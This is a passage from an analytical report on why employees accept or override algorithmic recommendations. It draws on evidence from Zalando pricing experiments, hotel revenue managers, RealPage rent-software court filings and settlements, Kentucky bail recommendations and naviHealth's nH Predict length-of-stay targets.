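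### What happened when companies blocked overrides

The hotel manager with the doubtful conference could never find out what the room would have earned at the other price. Zalando sells enough products to test the effect of its managers' overrides. It blocked a random share of them and compared the affected products with others on which the overrides went through.

At Zalando, the algorithm sets the price unless somebody intervenes. Category managers, each responsible for part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can propose a different discount, but only to lower the price. Pricing managers approve these proposals in batches that may contain thousands of products. They check whether the overall level of discounts in each country is acceptable rather than examining individual prices. During the study, overrides covered about 7% of daily prices but accounted for about 15% of revenue.

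Huelden and colleagues ran two experiments. The first covered 32,897 products and, to limit commercial risk, included only the half of the overrides that Zalando forecast would do worst. The second covered the whole range, about 650,000 products, and blocked overrides regardless of their expected quality. The table shows the effect of blocking on products that managers had tried to override.

| | Overrides expected to do worst | All overrides |
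|---|---|---|
| Countries | 12 | 8 |
| Length | 15 days | 13 days |
| Price | +30% | +14% |
| Units sold | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | No significant change |

The 237% figure is so large partly because the baseline profit was probably small, since some of these products were losing money under the managers' discounts. The result still shows that Zalando could identify a large set of overrides that hurt it. In the second experiment, blocking the overrides that the forecasts rated in the better half reduced profit. On average, the good and bad overrides roughly cancelled out.

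Huelden and colleagues trace many bad overrides to category managers who always propose the same discount in every country, because setting separate discounts for so many products and markets would be too much work. The algorithm might set a discount of 10% on a jacket in one country and 40% in another, but the manager's 30% applies in both. Lack of time can therefore lead to careless overrides as well as careless acceptance. Good overrides tend to come from knowledge of fashion trends that are hard to turn into data. Managers can also go beyond the safety limits that stop the algorithm from changing prices too abruptly.

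Two weeks is a short time to judge these discounts. Managers often propose them to clear stock that isn't selling, and the benefit may come later in the season. The experiments could therefore undervalue some overrides.

The researchers also measured only the overrides that managers proposed. They randomised whether an override took effect but didn't change the managers' pay, workload or exposure to blame. An average product category contains about 39,000 products, so managers had probably never looked closely at most of the prices they left unchanged. They may have doubted others but let them pass. In interviews with Huelden and colleagues, category managers confirmed that some of them distrusted the algorithm because they couldn't see how it worked, but that explains why people override it. Managers have little reason to fear blame for any single override, since nobody examines overrides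 individually during the approval process.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, found similarly mixed results at a car parts retailer. Merchants could override a data-driven tool's decisions about whether a shop should keep stocking a part, but these decisions did not cover prices. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. Overrides raised profitability for parts whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones, likely because the tool has less sales history for newer parts, which leaves more room for the merchant's own knowledge.

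A company that saw only the average might reasonably tell its merchants to stop overriding. It would then lose their good decisions on newer parts along with their bad ones on older parts, and some merchants would have to accept prices they were right to doubt. Like Zalando's experiments, this one is good evidence about the quality of overrides but provides almost none about the doubts that staff kept to themselves.

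### The reasons hotel managers give

Mohammed and Denizci Guillet interviewed 20 hotel revenue professionals with an average of nearly 14 years' experience, then surveyed 172 others in 30 countries. They asked the interviewees how they overrode their systems and why they did it that way.

Some interviewees overrode the software because they doubted it. One director of revenue said its "black-box feeling" led him to override it, and a revenue manager cited his superior knowledge of the market. Others described company rules. The consultant who disliked the limit on overrides said he always changed the system's inputs instead of the price because that was company policy. Another interviewee said her company also encouraged staff to override only the inputs.

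According to Mohammed and Denizci Guillet, managers felt that changing the inputs kept them within the rules and left evidence they could use to justify their decisions. This is the clearest sign in the interviews of staff protecting themselves, but they did so by choosing a safer way to override the software. They still got a different price, even if the acceptance rate didn't show it.

Performance measures can discourage overrides or encourage them. The consultant's indicator limited overrides, while another interviewee said he adjusted the system towards his own performance targets. Mohammed and Denizci Guillet classify his remark as anchoring, relying too heavily on a reference figure such as last year's rate. It could equally describe a sensible response to how his employer judges him. If a hotel rewards staff for high occupancy but its software maximises revenue, an employee may override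 a price he thinks is best for revenue because it would hurt his appraisal.

The interviews contain less about pressure from owners and general managers. One director of revenue said her general manager trusted her overrides because she had been right before when the system failed. This fits the prediction that people with a strong reputation defer less. In their guide for executives, Mohammed and Denizci Guillet warn hotels not to let "stakeholder pressures" unduly influence overrides. They mean pressure to change a price that the data support, which is the opposite of pressure to accept a bad one. *Heuristics and biases in human–algorithm interaction and hotel revenue management override decision-making* (Mohammed and Denizci Guillet, 2024) also reports that both organisational and personal factors affect how staff deal with these systems.

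The survey adds little about motives. Managers who relied on reference figures reported somewhat better hotel performance, and those who were more confident in their own judgement reported somewhat worse. Both links were weak, and a single survey can't show which came first. Managers who relied on reference figures also rated their overrides as less effective. The researchers didn't expect this result, and suggested afterwards that some managers use reference figures when overriding to comply with company policy and "not necessarily because they believe it is the best thing to do". This is close to following software despite doubting it, but these managers would be following a rule about how to override, not the software's price.

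Interviewees described their reasons in their own words, so the interviews come closer than the other studies to distinguishing employees whose incentives lead them to accept a price they doubt from those who accept it out of trust, habit or lack of time. But the main questions were about overriding, and the consultant didn't describe accepting a particular price that he thought was wrong. Such accounts were harder to find because all 20 interviewees overrode their systems and the survey accepted only people who did so too, which excluded anyone who accepted every price, whether from trust or fear. Of the 501 people who responded to the survey, 172 qualified and completed it.

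## Court filings and press reports on pressure to follow software prices

Zara let its managers override the software, and many did. RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to many of the largest American landlords, allegedly worked much harder to get its prices accepted. In January 2025 the Department of Justice and ten states filed an amended complaint accusing RealPage and six landlords of breaking antitrust law. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data about their rents and used its software to align their prices.

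That accusation depends heavily on how closely landlords followed the software. If property managers treated its recommendations as one opinion among several, it could hardly have aligned their rents. The government's lawyers therefore had reason to stress pressure and obedience, and RealPage to stress how freely its customers ignored the recommendations. The complaint draws on emails, training materials and testimony, which are stronger evidence than a lawyer's description, but the lawyers chose which ones to quote.

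Many of the defendants have since settled. RealPage reached a deal with the federal government in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. Multifamily Dive reported that eleven landlords agreed in May 2026 to pay $218 million to end a separate class action, also without admitting fault. In September 2026, the Department of Justice filed a proposed settlement with another landlord, Pinnacle. The claims described below are therefore allegations that have not been proven at trial.

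### From a rejected rent to the manager's boss

In the earlier example, the software recommends $1,900 a month for a two-bedroom apartment, although pile-driving will start under its windows in March. Each day, RealPage's main products recommend a rent for each floor plan (a group of similar apartments in a building) and use it to calculate the rent for each apartment. According to the complaint, RealPage asked property managers to review the recommendations by 9:30 each morning. A manager could accept a recommendation, keep the previous day's rent or enter a different one. Managers could accept recommendations in bulk but had to decline them one at a time.

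A manager who declined the software's recommended price, even to leave the rent unchanged, had to supply "specific business commentary". RealPage told clients that the reason should be something the software couldn't take into account, such as nearby construction, and that simply preferring another price wasn't enough. If a manager had shown an apartment to a dozen people and sensed that they were hesitating at $1,900, that might not have qualified, since the software already had data on visits and applications. Such a rule screens out both whims and knowledge that an experienced manager can't easily put into a sentence.

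A RealPage pricing adviser then reviewed the property manager's explanation. If the two agreed, the adviser approved the price within an hour. If they didn't, the adviser took the dispute to the landlord's regional manager, who was usually the property manager's boss. The adviser also did this if the property manager wanted to cut a rent that the software recommended raising. In a training session, a manager of these advisers told a client that the adviser would "stop the process" and contact the property manager's superiors, and called this a system of "checks and balances". The client approved of the system because it stopped property managers from acting on emotion.

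Fildes and Goodwin also recommended that forecasters explain their changes in writing, as a check on careless ones, but those forecasters don't have to defend their explanations to the company that sold the software. Some large landlords used their own revenue managers as reviewers. RealPage required these employees to take a several-day course, observe and lead pricing calls, and pass a written exam, so they too had learned the job from the supplier.

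In the pricing model, the written reason and the call to the boss both raise c, the burden of any override. A dispute may also draw the boss's attention to the property manager before anyone knows how the rent will turn out. A regional manager who has approved a lower rent can't easily blame the property manager if it proves too low, which would reduce O. If the regional manager insists on the software's rent and the apartment stays empty, the property manager also has a good defence, which would reduce A. Escalation may therefore make disagreement more unpleasant without making a failed override riskier for the property manager.

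RealPage also encouraged landlords to automate the daily decision on whether to accept its recommendations. Its auto-accept feature approved any recommendation within set limits, by default a change of up to 3% in a day and 8% in a week. Under a "partial" setting, a recommended rise of 5% with a limit of 4% went through as a rise of 4%. RealPage trained its advisers to suggest that landlords who didn't want the feature turn it on with limits of 0%, so that it accepted nothing. The advisers could then work on widening the limits. Internal training material said the eventual aim was for clients to "accept all recommendations", and advisers learned to have an "accountability conversation" with clients who held back.

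Rents approved by auto-accept can be examples of deference despite doubt only if somebody looked at them, disagreed and let them through. But the feature does make disagreeing harder to do passively, because a manager must act to stop a price rather than to accept it.

### Revenue instead of occupancy

Landlords who used RealPage's advisory service agreed to judge the software by revenue growth rather than occupancy. They also agreed to change their leasing agents' commissions to encourage behaviour consistent with revenue growth. Both are outcome measures, but the first applies to the software, not the staff.

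Whether a rent is too high can depend on the landlord's goal. In an invented building with 100 apartments, a rent of $1,850 would fill 97 of them and bring in $179,450 a month, while a rent of $2,000 would fill 92 and bring in $184,000. A property manager who has always worked to keep the building full sees eight empty apartments and thinks $2,000 is too high. She is wrong if the landlord cares about revenue, and her boss will tell her so when the adviser calls, but she is right if the landlord has promised a lender that the building will stay 95% full. Some of the staff who doubted RealPage's rents may have disagreed more with their employer's goal than with the software's forecast.

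A leasing agent who earns a flat fee for every signed lease benefits from low rents, because they make apartments easier to let. Linking the commission to revenue gives the agent less reason to press for a discount, whatever the agent thinks the right rent is. A landlord that made this change would probably see fewer requests to override the software's prices, but that drop would not be evidence that anyone was afraid.

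The government's lawyers also described features that held rents up, which suggests that some doubts were well founded. One was a "revenue protection" mode, which came on when the software forecast that a building would miss its target occupancy. The software then lowered its target number of leases and looked for the rent that would earn the most from those, instead of cutting the rent to attract more tenants. Clients couldn't turn this mode off. A RealPage data scientist explained that the model "really wants to reduce rent" but that the restriction prevented it. Another feature, the "governor", recommended the recent average rent on days when the software had calculated that a lower rent was best.

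In June 2023, a landlord with many vacancies in the busy summer season told RealPage that "something in your model is broken" because it wasn't cutting rents sharply. RealPage replied that the model predicted more revenue from fewer leases at higher prices. Another landlord complained that the software was recommending increases at a building with too many vacancies while similar buildings nearby were getting cheaper. These complaints are good evidence that users doubted the recommendations. But these landlords were clients who could cancel their contracts, while a property manager who raised the same doubt had to convince both the adviser and her own boss.

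### What former employees described

Haynes's *Class Action Complaint* (2023) gives a closer view of the people who set the rents because it includes statements from former employees of RealPage and its clients. Maya Haynes, a renter, sued RealPage and about thirty property companies in a federal court in Georgia. The complaint does not name the witnesses, although the plaintiffs in a related case had given the witnesses' names to the court and the defendants. Lawyers found these witnesses to support a case, so they are unlikely to be typical.

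One assistant manager reviewed RealPage's daily recommendations between 2020 and 2022. She said she knew the prices were "way too high", but that RealPage "barely budged" when she asked to deviate. In 2021, the first year her building used the software, the rent for a standard two-bedroom apartment rose from $1,650 to $2,100, or about 27%, with no improvements to the apartments.

No one in the retail and hotel studies described disbelieving particular prices so plainly. But she asked for a lower price and somebody overruled her, so this isn't quite deference despite doubt. It is also unclear whether she was right about what tenants would pay. Haynes quotes a RealPage executive as saying that average rents rose by 14% across 2021, so part of the increase would probably have happened anyway. If tenants signed at $2,100, the software had forecast better than she did, at least in a market where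 competing landlords may have been raising rents on the same advice.

A business manager at Pinnacle described recommendations during the pandemic to raise rents by $400 to $500 a month per apartment. "It was a nightmare. It was embarrassing," the manager said. This is closer to deference, because some of the rents did go up by several hundred dollars. The embarrassment suggests that the manager's objection was at least partly moral. But the manager's quoted words don't include a reason for going along with the increases, which could have been fear of blame, direct orders or a belief that tenants would pay.

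Some property companies allegedly applied pressure of their own. At Lincoln Property Company, leasing managers who wanted to deviate from RealPage's rates had to send a request to the corporate office. A former leasing consultant in Nashville recalled that the office rejected almost 99% of these requests and repeated that RealPage's "rates are what they are". A former RealPage adviser recalled a meeting in which the president of another management company learned that her staff had departed from the recommendations and asked why they weren't "following the model". Another former adviser said that at least some advisers told clients they had no discretion to override the recommendations.

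The 99% figure is one person's impression, and a leasing consultant in one city may not have seen many of the company's decisions. If it is anywhere near correct, it would change how people behave even when they are sure of themselves. In the pricing model, a manager who expects equal blame for both errors (A and O both 10) overrides once her doubt passes 0.50. Suppose asking takes a little effort, counted as 0.1 in the model. If she can enter her own price, her threshold rises only to 0.505. If only one request in a hundred succeeds, she has to ask a hundred times, on average, for each price she changes. The total effort per changed price is then 10, which raises her threshold to 1.00. She has no reason to ask even when she is certain, and once she stops asking, the records make her look like someone who agrees with the software.

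Fear of blame might lead her to do the opposite. A manager who cared only about protecting herself would keep asking head office for lower rents even when she expected it to refuse, because nobody could blame her for an empty apartment if she had the refusal to show.

Tracking could discourage employees from asking to deviate from the software's prices. Haynes alleges that a new version of the software in 2019 recorded which employees had asked to deviate, along with the client's overall acceptance rate, and that its purpose was to help landlords discipline staff. Such a system would record even a refused request under the employee's name. The allegation does not show that landlords scored individual employees on compliance, since a company can collect these names without using them in appraisals. But a landlord that wanted to do so would have had the data.

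According to Haynes, RealPage also held quarterly meetings with many clients to review how closely they had followed its recommendations and to estimate the revenue they had lost by deviating. Hotels have no agreed way to tell whether an override succeeded, but RealPage offered landlords its own estimate. That estimate was hardly neutral, because RealPage benefited if ignoring its software looked expensive. A property manager whose boss had just seen it would have found it hard to argue that her overrides had made money.

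Employers had another explanation for refusing so many requests. Paul Bergeron's *Revenue Management: Why It Works*, an article for the National Apartment Association that Haynes dates to 2015, quotes Lincoln's director of revenue management. She said she turned down requests based on what the previous tenant had paid, and those based on a few viewings when the building was already meeting its goals. A pricing manager at another landlord, Kettler, said he refused requests that came from anxiety after a couple of slow weeks. He did allow overrides after evictions, when a landlord has one or two weeks to find a new tenant instead of the usual 60 days. If most requests at Lincoln were weak, a high refusal rate might have been good management, but refusing nearly all of them would still have discouraged employees who had good reasons for a request.

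### The claim about pay

Haynes also alleges that some property management staff had their pay tied to compliance with RealPage's recommendations. If true, this would matter more to the first claim about deference than anything else in the court filings. But the passage cited as support, from Bergeron's article, describes almost the reverse.

Amy Smith, managing partner of a small Arizona landlord called Bella, told Bergeron that property and regional managers often have part of their pay tied to a property's performance, occupancy or revenue. She found that this made them cautious about rents, and that until they trusted the system, they would be tempted to override it when rents looked too aggressive. Haynes's lawyers quoted her remark about temptation, adding "RealPage pricing" in brackets before her word "algorithm". They then presented pay linked to compliance, which Smith hadn't mentioned,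 as a way to discourage overrides.

Smith kept the decision away from people with that incentive by giving the final say on overrides to her marketing director, whose pay didn't depend directly on how any one building performed. Executives at Lincoln and Kettler likewise insisted that whoever reviewed override requests should not have a bonus tied to revenue. This would reduce overrides without rewarding anyone for agreeing with the software. The reviewer has less to lose than the property manager if a high rent leaves apartments empty, and so may be more willing to approve the software's price.

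The article supports the pricing model, in which an outcome measure lowers the override threshold, but only weakly, since Smith was giving her impressions in a trade article that promotes revenue management. Her managers also may not always have been acting on their doubts. Someone with an occupancy bonus might cut a rent from $2,000 to $1,850 while believing that $2,000 would earn the landlord more. Lincoln had considered a bonus for revenue growth above the local market's, so a building that grew by 7% where the market grew by 4% would earn a bonus on the three-point difference. That would at least separate a manager's results from the general rise or fall in rents.

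### How often landlords followed the software

RealPage (2024) answered many of the earlier accusations in a public statement before the government first sued in August of that year. It said customers always have "100% discretion" to accept or reject recommendations, are "never punished" for declining them, and accept them far less often than critics had alleged.

RealPage's customers, however, are landlords, who can have complete discretion over rents while giving their property managers almost none. A landlord might also punish an employee for declining a recommendation even if RealPage would never punish the landlord for doing so. RealPage's statement is therefore compatible with much of what the former employees described at Lincoln, but not with the claim that advisers told clients they couldn't override recommendations.

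The government's own figures on acceptance rates support RealPage. Haynes alleges that property managers agreed to adopt the recommended prices "up to 80%-90% of the time". The Department of Justice puts the national average acceptance rate for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023 at 40% to 50%, using RealPage's 1% definition of acceptance. The government argued that this definition is too narrow and offered two wider ones.

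| Distance from the recommended price | Range for a $2,000 recommendation | Share of final prices |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1% | $1,980 to $2,020 | 40–50% |
| Within 2.5% | $1,950 to $2,050 | Nearly 60% |
| Within 5% | $1,900 to $2,100 | Over 85% |

The government's argument has some merit. A landlord who would have charged $1,800 but charges $1,950 after seeing a recommendation of $2,000 has moved three-quarters of the way to the software's price, yet RealPage's definition counts that as a rejection. One RealPage employee said the gap between the recommended price and the final price was a better guide to the software's influence than a count of acceptances.

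But the 85% figure is a poor measure of how often managers obeyed the software, let alone deferred to its judgment, because the 5% range also includes many outright rejections. Suppose yesterday's rent was $2,000, the software recommends $2,100, and the manager refuses and keeps the rent at $2,000. Her price is within the range because it is only 4.8% below the recommendation. Rents seldom need to change much overnight, and in some circumstances RealPage's newer software capped a recommended increase at 5%. A manager could have rejected every capped increase and still contributed to the 85% figure.

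More than half of the final prices differed from the recommendation by over 1%, despite the written reasons, the advisers and the calls to regional managers. This counts against the idea that such pressure makes staff give in. Managers of Zara's company-owned stores, who had no compliance measure, charged exactly the recommended clearance price 61% of the time. The comparison is rough, because setting clearance prices is very different from setting rents. The pressure may also have been a response to frequent overrides, and without it the acceptance rate might have been lower (say, 20%). The average could also hide large differences between landlords. RealPage says that acceptance rates vary widely, and an executive at one landlord, ECI Group, said in 2019 that its staff rarely overrode an older RealPage product.

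Market conditions also affected acceptance. At a meeting of RealPage's users in May 2021, an employee said that acceptance had grown by 11% in six months and was almost back to its level before the pandemic. Rents were recovering at the time, so landlords were probably more willing to follow software that recommended increases. One person at the meeting said the software had been too slow to respond at about a third of the buildings they managed, and that they were charging more than it recommended. Some users therefore thought RealPage's prices were too low, although the witnesses in Haynes's complaint thought they were too high.

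Court filings like these can show that pressure existed. The two complaints contain broadly similar accounts of the written reasons, the advisers and the review by superiors, and the government's lawyers could quote RealPage's own training material. The filings can't show how many prices people accepted because of that pressure, since neither side recorded what property managers thought each rent should be. RealPage's data might allow a partial test, because they cover the years before and after the software allegedly began naming staff in 2019. If acceptance rose more at landlords who used the names in appraisals than at those who didn't, tracking would be a plausible cause. But the pandemic began soon afterwards, which would make the comparison difficult.

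### Written reasons at Amazon

In 2018, Bloomberg reported on an Amazon programme known internally as "hands off the wheel", which moved work such as forecasting demand, ordering stock and negotiating prices from retail staff to software. Managers had to justify overriding the software, and they grew reluctant to do so.

This account is more informative than a single acceptance rate because it shows a change over time, which the pricing model predicts when c rises. It also avoids one complication of the RealPage case, since Amazon both employed the managers and owned the software, so no outside supplier was defending a product. But the managers could have become reluctant to override the software for several reasons. They may have found it tiresome to explain each override, thought it unwise to resist a programme their employer plainly wanted to succeed, or seen the software do well and begun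 to trust it. Only the last reason would mean they had stopped doubting its decisions.

### What the settlement changed

The federal settlement with RealPage deals mainly with confidential data, but some of its terms affect how companies can press staff to accept a price. Fortune (2025) reported that RealPage would pay no damages. WSOC-TV reported that a North Carolina judge later approved the deal, and MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported the approval on 18 May.

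Under the terms published by the Department of Justice, RealPage may not offer software that prohibits, discourages or impedes overrides in any way. It may not require landlords to accept its prices or reward them for doing so, and it may not give its own employees incentives to get landlords to accept them. Users must set their own limits for auto-accept, so a landlord can no longer leave the feature at RealPage's default of 3% a day. Advisers may still discuss rents with individual clients if they use only public data or the client's own.

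Other terms may reduce the number of recommendations that staff have reason to doubt. The software is no longer allowed to lower its target number of leases to avoid cutting rents, as revenue protection mode did. Any limit on how much a recommendation can change must also apply equally to increases and decreases. The software should then recommend lower rents more often for a half-empty building, and the property manager would have less need to override it.

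These terms bind RealPage and don't govern how landlords manage their employees. They expressly allow landlords to keep records in the software of why someone rejected a price, so a landlord can still ask for a written explanation. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina's *Final Judgment* (2026) in the case against Greystar, one of the largest landlords, similarly bars the company from using commercial pricing software that requires it to accept recommended rents or gives it a financial incentive to do so. That protects Greystar from its software supplier but doesn't give its property managers the same protection.

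The manager of the apartment above the pile-driving should therefore be able to enter $1,750 without obstruction from RealPage's software. Her employer can still ask for her reasons, require her regional manager's approval and count her overrides when setting her bonus.

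## Evidence from bail, health insurance and child welfare

A few other occupations offer clearer evidence than the RealPage filings about why people follow an algorithm's recommendations. A change in Kentucky law gave bail judges a new recommendation but almost no new information, so any change in their decisions needs an explanation other than new information. Staff at an American health insurer had a numerical target for staying close to an algorithm's predictions, and several doubted those predictions.

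### A recommendation with no new information

After an arrest in Kentucky, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial. The judge can set money bail, which keeps defendants in jail if they can't pay, or take the more lenient option of releasing them without requiring money. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied about 131,000 of these decisions from March 2011 to June 2013.

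Throughout that time, court officers scored defendants with the same checklist. McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, that a new charge while another case was pending added seven points and a previous misdemeanour conviction added two. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. An officer then described the case to a judge by phone and could give the risk level but not the score. The judge decided within a few minutes.

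In June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for those at high risk and didn't change the checklist. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk."

A recommendation to release a defendant told the judge nothing new about him if the judge already knew he was at moderate risk. If recommendations affect people only through the information they carry, this one should have had no effect. McLaughlin and Spiess drew the same distinction between information and recommendation in theory, but hotel pricing software usually presents the forecast and the recommended price together.

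Judges did become more lenient towards low- and moderate-risk defendants, while their treatment of high-risk defendants barely changed.

| Defendants | Comparison rate of release without money bail | Estimated rise | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at low or moderate risk | 31% | 15 points | About 50% |
| Misdemeanour charge and a score of 0 | 66% | 15 points | About 22% |
| Just below the high-risk line | 16% | 6.2 points | About 40% |
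| Just below the line, after a correction | 16% | 4.6 to 6.2 points | 30–40% |

The figures for defendants near the line come from comparing people who scored 13, and so got the recommendation, with people who scored 14 and didn't. Before the law, people who scored 13 were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail, partly because the judge heard "moderate" instead of "high". Afterwards the gap was 12.7 points, and Albright attributes the extra 6.2 to the recommendation.

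The correction is necessary because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Some judges may have become more lenient because they were now learning the risk level for the first time. To estimate how often judges had already used it, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. Crossing that line changed the release rate by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% lowers the estimate to as little as 4.6 points. These figures are uncertain because less than three months of the data come from before the law.

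An earlier version of the paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024), gives the effect as a 50% rise for marginal cases, and other accounts, including McKay and Ozer et al., often repeat that figure. The 2025 version gives 50% for all low- and moderate-risk cases before the correction, and 30% to 40% for marginal cases after it.

The effect is large, but judges still overrode the recommendation for most of the defendants it covered. If the rate of release without money bail rose by 15 points from 31%, it reached 46%. For defendants who scored 13, the rate rose by about 10 points from 18%, so more than 70% still faced money bail.

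A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms based on risk scores in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied widely in how closely they followed the recommendations. This is compatible with Albright's results, since judges can drop money bail for people who would have paid it anyway, which leaves incarceration unchanged. Because judges varied so much, an average effect could come from a minority who changed their habits a great deal. Hotel managers may vary just as much in how closely they follow pricing software.

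### Did the recommendation protect the judges?

Albright's explanation is that judges risked less blame for one kind of mistake when they followed the recommendation. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the public can see the error and blame the judge. If the legislature recommended release, some of that blame may fall on the legislature instead.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could change a decision. Suppose a needless detention does 1 unit of damage to the judge's reputation and a release that goes wrong does 5. Half of the defendants who face money bail can't pay it, so setting bail does 0.5 units of damage on average. She therefore releases only defendants whose chance of misconduct is below 10%. If the recommendation reduces the damage from a bad release from 5 units to 3, her limit rises to about 17%. She now releases a defendant with a 15% chance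 of misconduct, although she knows nothing new about him.

The data fit this account but don't establish it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares two theories, that recommendations change only what judges predict and that they change the consequences judges face for errors. The results are strong evidence against the first, but the second assumes that those consequences are only reputational. Judges may instead have felt they should do what the legislature wanted, or have taken the law as guidance on how much risk the state would tolerate. Some may have preferred not to give a reason, even a two-word one. An undated abstract of the paper mentions only a change in "the cost of certain decisions", which is about all the data can support.

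The direct evidence of blame is anecdotal. Albright cites reports that judges in New York City routinely said they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail killed someone, and the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail hadn't matched the risk assessment.

Elections offer a better test because they change how exposed judges are to criticism while leaving their information almost unchanged. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a study of bail decisions around competitive partisan elections, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and rates of misconduct hardly changed. Because the effect faded so quickly, the judges probably hadn't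 just learned to trust the algorithm. However, a judge who wanted to look tough before an election might have detained more high-risk defendants even without a recommendation. Evidence that judges also became more willing to follow recommendations to release people would be more convincing.

It is also unclear whether the Kentucky judges were acting against their own judgement. Before the law took effect, a judge who thought a defendant was safe to release might have set money bail to protect herself. The recommendation would then have freed her to do what she thought was right, rather than led her to follow advice she doubted. Another judge might have used the same recommendation as an excuse to release people she thought were dangerous.

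The Kentucky result suggests that a recommended price can influence staff even when they have already seen the forecast behind it. A hotel group could test this by giving some managers the forecast alone and others the forecast with a recommended price. The effect might be smaller than in Kentucky, because a state legislature has far more authority over judges than a software supplier has over hotel managers. But a hotel manager's employer can also score her on whether she follows the recommendation.

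### A 1% target at naviHealth

UnitedHealth Group, the largest health insurer in the United States, bought naviHealth in 2020. NaviHealth manages nursing-home care for people with Medicare Advantage, a privately run version of the public insurance for older Americans. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares each patient with records of about 6 million others to predict how many days of care the patient will need.

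Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT investigated how naviHealth's staff used these predictions. Their 2023 articles appear in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*. The staff most affected were case managers, many of them experienced therapists. They gathered medical records, ran the algorithm and decided whether to press for more days. A company doctor then made the final payment decision.

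According to internal documents, naviHealth set case managers a target in 2022 of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the predicted number of days. In 2023, it narrowed the target to less than 1%. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so if the algorithm allotted ten patients 100 days in total, they could stay for no more than 101.

One difficult case could easily exceed that margin. A nursing-home trade group told a Senate inquiry about a patient whose predicted stay was 13.2 days but whose prescription for intravenous medicine ran 16 days beyond that. If one of the ten patients needed 16 extra days, the other nine would have to leave a combined 15 days early, or 13 days under the earlier 3% target.

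This is the clearest compliance measure in the evidence, although it compares the result with the algorithm's prediction instead of counting overrides. An equivalent rule for hotels would require a manager to keep her average price within 1% of the average recommendation. If the software recommended 100 prices averaging $200, she could cut four of them by $50 each. A fifth such cut would break the rule, however good her reason, unless she raised other prices above the recommendation.

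Staff doubted the algorithm's predictions. In 2021, employees complained in internal messages that the company was ending payment for patients they had marked as not ready to leave, including two who still needed intravenous antibiotics. One case manager told Ross and Herman about a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure and kidney disease. The algorithm predicted a 17-day stay, which the case manager immediately doubted. Several former employees said the tool helped them understand patients' needs, so the doubts didn't come from a general aversion to algorithms. Staff objected to managers who treated its prediction as a deadline.

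According to former employees, managers questioned people who departed from the prediction and suggested retraining those who did it repeatedly. Missing the target could lead to discipline, including dismissal. Amber Lynch, a case manager, said naviHealth put her on a performance plan and then fired her in 2023 for failing to meet performance goals, including the one for length of stay. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, so the length-of-stay target was not the only reason.

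Case managers said the company refused most of their requests for longer stays. As with the leasing managers at Lincoln Property Company, repeated refusals gave them little reason to keep asking. But they don't seem to have given in completely. An internal presentation showed that a group of case managers met the 1% target early in 2023, then drifted above it in the summer. They may have been standing up for patients, or patients may have been staying longer for reasons the case managers couldn't control, such as appeals, which typically added several days.

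Avoiding blame and meeting the compliance measure gave case managers opposite incentives here, so the two motives are easier to tell apart than in a hotel. Patients' families were angry about short stays, and some screamed at Lynch. A case manager who wanted only to avoid their anger would have asked for more days. If case managers recommended ending payment for people they thought were still too ill, their employer's demands are a better explanation than fear of the families. Lynch did try to deflect the families' blame, but onto a company doctor rather than the software. She told them that she was only a messenger and that the doctor made the decision.

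That doctor was supposed to be a second check. When staff complained about one reviewer who kept rejecting their recommendations, a supervisor replied that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A prediction could therefore get past a case manager who doubted it but feared for her job, and then past a doctor who had no doubts because he hadn't read her notes. A hotel that adds a regional manager to approve prices could have the same problem.

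UnitedHealth told STAT that claims that naviHealth uses the tool to deny care, or gives employees incentives to do so, "are false". It said that medical directors make decisions according to Medicare's rules and that it judges employees on many factors. A naviHealth spokesperson said that the 1% target was one of several measures and that the company didn't apply it to individual patients' care.

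The last point may be literally true, since a target for an average doesn't determine any single decision, but the target can't lower the average without shortening someone's stay. In its reply, the company also didn't say how much the target counted in appraisals. Ross and Herman had internal documents, but they interviewed only a handful of former employees, most of them anonymous. Nobody has published figures on how many recommendations the target changed.

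### What the lawsuit may reveal

The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who had broken his leg and ankle, sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, the insurance critic Potter (2026) explains the origin of a widely quoted claim that the algorithm is wrong 90% of the time. The complaint alleges that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Those who appealed probably had stronger cases than most, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how often the algorithm was wrong or how often the case managers' doubts were right.

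The judge dismissed several claims but allowed two based on the insurance contract to continue. Those two depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its promise that clinical staff and doctors would decide insurance claims. The company says nH Predict doesn't make coverage decisions, and the court has left that dispute for a later stage.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) is the most useful development on compliance measures. It requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this kind of care. It covers documents from November 2017 onward, well before UnitedHealth began using nH Predict in July 2019. The court rejected a broader request for the disciplinary records of every naviHealth employee.

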